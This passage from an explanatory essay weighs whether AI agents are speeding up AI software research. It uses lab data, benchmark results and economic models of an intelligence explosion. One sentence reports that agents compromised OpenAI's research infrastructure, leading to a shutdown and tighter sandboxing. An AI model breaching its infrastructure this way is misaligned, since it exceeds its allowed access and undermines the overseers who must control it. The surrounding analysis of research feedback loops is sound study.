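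A third test measures how well models judge which research is worth doing. Anthropic collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. It estimates that other researchers agree with the resulting labels 77 percent of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time when given the most time to think, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With 92 pairs, that is about two standard errors above chance. The test measures agreement with the consensus of experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

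The tests fit OpenAI's description of its agents as effective at well-defined work under human direction. They suggest that by autumn 2026 AI could do much of a researcher's work but was much weaker at finding new training methods. In algorithm theory, by contrast, AI had just found ideas that had eluded experts for decades. Unlike a proof, which can be checked at once, a training method has to be tried at some expense, often at several scales, before anyone knows whether it works.

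### Did the agents come first?

A model is released months after most of the research behind it. Researchers must find an improvement, test it, and combine it with others before the main training run starts. The largest runs take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites, and further training and testing follow. So most of the ideas in a model released in February 2026 date from 2025 or earlier.

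| 2026 | AI labour at OpenAI | Released models |
|---|---|---|
| January | Median researcher uses agents modestly | |
| February | | Loss curve bends |
| March | Agents complete 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks | |
| June | Agents' total running time still about to pass human working time | |
| August | 3.1 agent days for each human day | |
| October | Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | |
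| November | | GPT-6.2 Astra, with much lower loss than GPT-5.2 |

AI labour is unlikely to have caused the acceleration, because most of the growth in the agents' work came after February, and much of it after June. Agents may well have helped with the later models, especially by fixing faults that can delay a large training run. But even GPT-6.2, released in November, must have finished pretraining some time earlier, so it can have benefited from only part of the summer's increase. The agents' autumn work will mostly appear in models released in 2027. This is consistent with Pachocki's view that AI could help to bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would come after the acceleration in his data.

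The case that AI labour explains the speed-up is somewhat stronger at Anthropic, because METR concluded from the company's internal evidence that AI was sustaining the faster pace. METR accepts that the start of that speed-up has the same timing problem.

These records do not yet show a large rise in AI labour followed by faster software progress, which is what would confirm the input argument. They also do not count much against it, because the effects of the rise have had little time to appear. They count more strongly against the idea that AI software improves at a fixed yearly rate. The pace of capability improvement roughly doubled at two companies, a year apart, and the most likely cause of at least the first change was a new training method developed by people.

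The companies must already have some of the data that would separate the effect of AI labour from other causes. The most useful would be a monthly record of how much computation it takes to reach the same loss on a fixed training text, at several model sizes. That would remove the effects of larger runs and better data, and show any gains that depend on scale. Dating each improvement by when researchers first confirmed it, rather than by when a model containing it came out, would fix most of the timing problem. A company could also record whether a person or an AI agent proposed each improvement, although the credit would often be hard to divide.

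Even a perfect record of this kind would leave AI labour and computing power rising together. Interruptions could help to separate their effects. On July 20, OpenAI shut down its reinforcement learning system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. That cut one kind of research computing for reasons unrelated to how well the research was going, which is what economists look for in an instrumental variable. But researchers adapt to interruptions. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure systems in August, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59 percent within a week, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of what they had lost. Taking away the coding agents for a month while leaving the computers running would be far more informative, as would giving randomly chosen teams a much smaller budget for agents than the rest.

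## What could hold AI-driven research to the old pace?

Even if AI systems take over all the research at an AI company, any of three limits could keep software progress close to its old pace. Improvements may become harder to find as fast as the AI workforce grows, testing them may take more computing power than the company has, or the work may be impossible to divide among so many researchers. Economists have recently built models of all three limits but have very little data to put into them. A limit could keep progress near the old rate however much AI labour is added, or it could only reduce the speed-up.

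### Ideas that get harder to find

AI software differs from a chess engine or a SAT solver in that it can do research on its own successor. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, research input is therefore proportional to efficiency, or I = kA for some constant *k*. The law of motion then becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

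The constants set the starting pace, and the exponent λ − β determines how it changes. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β (r above 1), because the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down if r is below 1.

The equation has an exact solution: efficiency after time *t* is its starting value times (1 − d·g·t)^(−1/d), where *g* is the starting growth rate and *d* is λ − β. When *d* is positive, efficiency becomes infinite at t = 1/(d·g), much as computing speed did for Yudkowsky's researchers who ran on their own chips. When *d* is negative, efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

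That slowdown can be very gradual. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, 0.392 and 0.476, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.084). After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it is still at 82 percent of its starting value, and it falls to half only after a gain of about 3,800 times. If research input stayed constant instead, a tenfold gain would cut the rate to a third. (Stockfish does no research on chess engines, so this only borrows its exponents for a field where the feedback exists.)

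The number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, either. If computing power grows at a rate g_K, the AI workforce grows at g_K + g_A, because more chips and better software both add researchers. Steady growth then requires g_A = r(g_K + g_A), which rearranges to

g_A = r·g_K/(1 − r)

If the input to human research grew at the same rate g_K, it would produce growth of only r·g_K. The feedback therefore multiplies the long-run pace by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5.7 when r is 0.825, the value for Stockfish. Diminishing returns can stop progress from accelerating indefinitely, but they would bring it back to the old pace only if r were close to zero or the supply of new chips slowed sharply.

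For AI software, r may well be above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought concluded that software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort. They estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months for language models. This was a compromise between eight months, based on the computation needed for training, and about four months, based on the cost of running a model, which fell partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90 percent intervals extend below 1.

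Chan and colleagues give reasons why such estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew along with the software, and some methods work well only at large scale, so r would probably be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. They also measure the workforce only by its size, although one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones cannot.

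Even a reliable value of r would not be enough to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues use exponents of 1.40 and 1.01, which give an r of 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when the software is several hundred times as efficient. Exponents one fifth as large give the same r, but each doubling would take 95 percent as long as the one before. Progress would then become ten times as fast only after more than six years and a several-trillion-fold gain in efficiency, and software may reach its physical limits before that.

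Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates AI-driven research with such a limit. The simulation starts when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Forethought judged, partly from surveys of AI researchers, that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. If 900 times the labour makes progress 8 times as fast, the exponent is 0.31, a little below Stockfish's λ of 0.39.

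After that, r determines whether each doubling comes sooner or later than the last. Forethought draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It then lowers r steadily to zero as the software approaches its limit, which it puts between a million and ten quadrillion times the starting efficiency.

Under these assumptions, there is about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten will. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from better software and more computing power combined, so three years of it requires about six years' worth of software gains. Much of this comes from the initial jump, since one year of software progress at eight times its old pace equals four years of overall progress, even if r is exactly 1 and the pace rises no further.

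Forethought also estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate after the jump. This follows from the range it chose for r, since values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6 are above 1 about 58 percent of the time. The estimate is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement, and Forethought says it has little faith in the specific numbers.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the ECI, where a 1 percent gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They take r to be 1, because efficiency and research input both roughly tripled each year. The loop can then sustain itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 percent,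 or about 15 percent per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, but Anthropic's engineers later estimated it made them four times as productive. That is a 9 percent increase in productivity per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

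That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed r. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmarks, while research input still tripled, r would be 1.6. The threshold would then fall to about 9 percent per point, the same as the estimate for recent models. By autumn 2026, Anthropic's staff were also reporting a twelvefold productivity gain with newer models.

Agents may run out of easy improvements sooner than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. This was a single run, but SATLUTION's agents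 also made their fastest progress in the first few cycles.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps, each responsible for half the cost, and agents make one almost free. Training becomes twice as efficient, then stops improving until someone works on the other step. Progress can therefore be much faster than the old pace for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially where a computer can quickly check whether a change has worked.

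### Computing power for experiments

An AI company uses the same kinds of chips to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Agents now compete for that computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

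Better software enlarges the AI workforce without adding any chips, and Ho and Whitfill calculated how much this could weaken the feedback. They treat research input as a combination of labour *L* and experiment compute *K*:

I = L^(1−ε)·K^ε

A company that spends its money well moves it between researchers and chips until another dollar buys the same progress from either. At that point, the exponent ε (epsilon) equals computing's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 59 and 75 percent, and use two thirds. If *K* stays fixed while labour grows in proportion to *A*, research input grows only as A^(1/3), and the growth rate of efficiency varies as A^(λ/3−β). Progress then accelerates only if r/3 is above 1, and their central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9, put r/3 between 0.4 and 0.63.

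That makes a lasting acceleration unlikely, but it still allows a large speed-up. In the same equation, Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour raises research input by 900^(1/3), or 9.7 times. If λ is 1, r is 1.2, efficiency had been growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, and the company adds no more chips, software progress would jump to almost ten times its old pace, then slow as the easy improvements ran out. It would return to the old pace after about 20 months, by which time it would have made about four years' worth of progress at that pace. If computing power instead kept growing as fast as research input used to, progress would eventually settle at 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.7, times its old pace.

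These results assume that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments to some extent. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is 1 in Ho and Whitfill's equation. When σ is below 1, adding labour without adding experiments eventually achieves almost nothing. When it is above 1, enough labour can largely replace experiments. With computing at two thirds of spending, *m* times as much labour raises research input by a factor of

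[(1/3)·m^ρ + 2/3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table applies this formula to 900 times as much labour with no extra chips.

| σ | Increase in research input | Highest possible increase with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 5.1 times |
| 1 | 9.7 times | No limit |
| 2 | 114 times | No limit |

If σ were 0.5, AI researchers could not go much faster than the old pace; even with λ at 1, a practically unlimited AI workforce would make progress at only one and a half times that pace until the company bought more chips or learned to get more out of each experiment.

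The evidence on σ is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it for AI companies from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the available data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established whether they have to.

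*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) draws on estimates for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. Those estimates come from differences between the people in a team, so they may not apply to labour and chips. But Jones also points to economics as evidence for a low σ. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime, yet the field has not sped up nearly as much.

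Jones uses this reasoning mainly for tasks that AI cannot do. In Jones's model, a laboratory can move its budget towards whatever is slowing it down. Suppose that labour makes up two thirds of research spending, as official figures suggest for research in general, and that people still have to do a fraction *h* of their present tasks. With a σ of 0.5, even infinitely productive AI can speed up progress by a factor of at most 1/(2h/3)². That is 4 if AI does a quarter of the tasks people do now, 9 if it does half, and 225 if it does 90 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that feedback requires AI to take on more kinds of research task, as well as to do each one with less computation.

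In Jones's model, bottlenecks therefore limit progress to a multiple of its old pace, and that multiple grows quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Jones expects the largest speed-ups in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. The results in algorithm theory fit that expectation. However, SATLUTION's testing cost far more than its language models, which suggests that some software research depends heavily on experiments.

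People who expect a larger speed-up doubt that experiments need as much computing power as companies now use for them. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, which Forethought cites, AI researchers guessed that they would work 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If ε were two thirds and λ were 1, the slowdown would be 78 percent. The researchers' answer implies an ε of only 0.22, which would put the returns to labour between 0.9 and 1.5, a range that includes the threshold. The researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced, but it is also a guess that present spending shares would still apply with 900 times as much labour.

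Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Chan and colleagues explain why this may not be enough. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can use the gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. A test at a tenth of that run's scale still needs a tenth of its computing power, which is as much as before. The efficiency gain therefore helps with experiments only if researchers can learn what they need from tests that shrink relative to the largest runs.

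AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to some extent by running smaller experiments. Researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. But small tests can miss methods that work well only at large scale, such as the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only up to a level set by the size of the training run, so progress in capabilities would stop if the number of chips were fixed. They also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that depend on scale because they expected to train ever larger models. If chips were scarce, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs.

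AI researchers could also choose experiments better. If Claude Opus 5.5's lead over human experts on TasteVal carried over to a whole company, the effect would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. With ε at two thirds, research input would rise to 1.7 times its previous level.

For progress to keep accelerating, though, experiments would have to become more informative as the software improves. With each doubling of efficiency, researchers would have to learn about 68 percent more per unit of computing power if r is 1.2, or 22 percent more if r is 1.9. Models' efficiency on TasteVal doubled every three months or so, which suggests that gains of this size are possible, but this trend covers less than a year and only tasks that someone else had chosen.

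### Dividing the work

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could support about 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than current ones. They divide the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that AI agents used, in one set of research tasks, for work that takes a person up to a day. Running that many AI researchers would leave no computing power for customers, but even a small fraction of them would far outnumber the few thousand people who do research at such companies.

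According to the law of motion, a million times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast if λ is 1, and about 225 times as fast if λ is 0.39. In both cases, enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Unlike a second factory, which can make as many goods as the first, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore have to do different work, much of which has to wait for earlier results. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, making and testing changes.

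Faster researchers avoid part of this problem. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, of which 60 are work that others could share, 20 are thinking in which each step depends on the last, and 20 are waiting for an experiment.

| Researchers | Time needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 100 days | |
| A million at human speed | 40 days | 2.5 times |
| One at 30 times human speed | 23 days | 4.4 times |
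| A million at 30 times human speed | 21 days | 4.8 times |

In this example, one fast researcher does better than a million slow ones, and the experiment soon takes up nearly all the remaining time. If the experiment took 10 days instead of 20, the fast team would finish in 11 days. Forethought's simulation, by contrast, counts 30 copies working at 30 times human speed as 900 times the labour, although 900 copies at human speed would probably achieve less.

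*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a stronger version of the argument, in which new insights depend entirely on sequential thinking. Adding agents would then not produce insights any faster, but an AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than four days. More agents may not help with a single hard problem, but a field has many problems, and separate agents can work on them at the same time. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems on one day, after its AI had tried thousands.

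Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets people or AI systems divide research and combine the results, such as the agent teams that Anthropic has developed. Research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. To put this into the law of motion, suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grows as A^φ, with φ (phi) below 1. Once this becomes the tighter limit, the growth rate varies as A^(λφ−β), so progress accelerates only if φ is above 1/r. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise that number by more than about 78 percent for progress to accelerate. With an r of 1.9, it would have to raise it by more than about 44 percent.

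Nobody has measured φ. AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and results immediately. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many can work together, but that increase would happen only once. Current copies of a model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. One way to measure the limit would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time.

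In Trammell's least favourable case, automating research may still raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating. A limit on dividing the work would therefore make the gain from millions of AI researchers much smaller, but might not return progress to its old pace. The limit would also matter less if the AI researchers were faster or better than people, as well as more numerous.

The time needed to produce each generation of AI could also limit the pace. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that this time probably has a minimum, however capable the researchers become. If each generation improves on the last by the same factor, progress accelerates until generations take the minimum time to produce. It then continues exponentially at a steady rate, set by that minimum rather than by the speed of human researchers.

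The new pace depends on that minimum. If every generation doubled efficiency and took three months, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year, which is about 1.5 times as fast as the recent sixfold on a logarithmic scale. With one-month generations, it would grow about 4,000-fold a year, or 4.6 times as fast. The largest training runs now take three months or more, but a company can keep improving a model after its main training run or use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. When Forethought added retraining to its simulation and put part of the software gains toward faster training runs, its broad conclusions stayed the same. With three-month generations, progress would stay within sixfold a year only if each generation improved efficiency by no more than about 57 percent.
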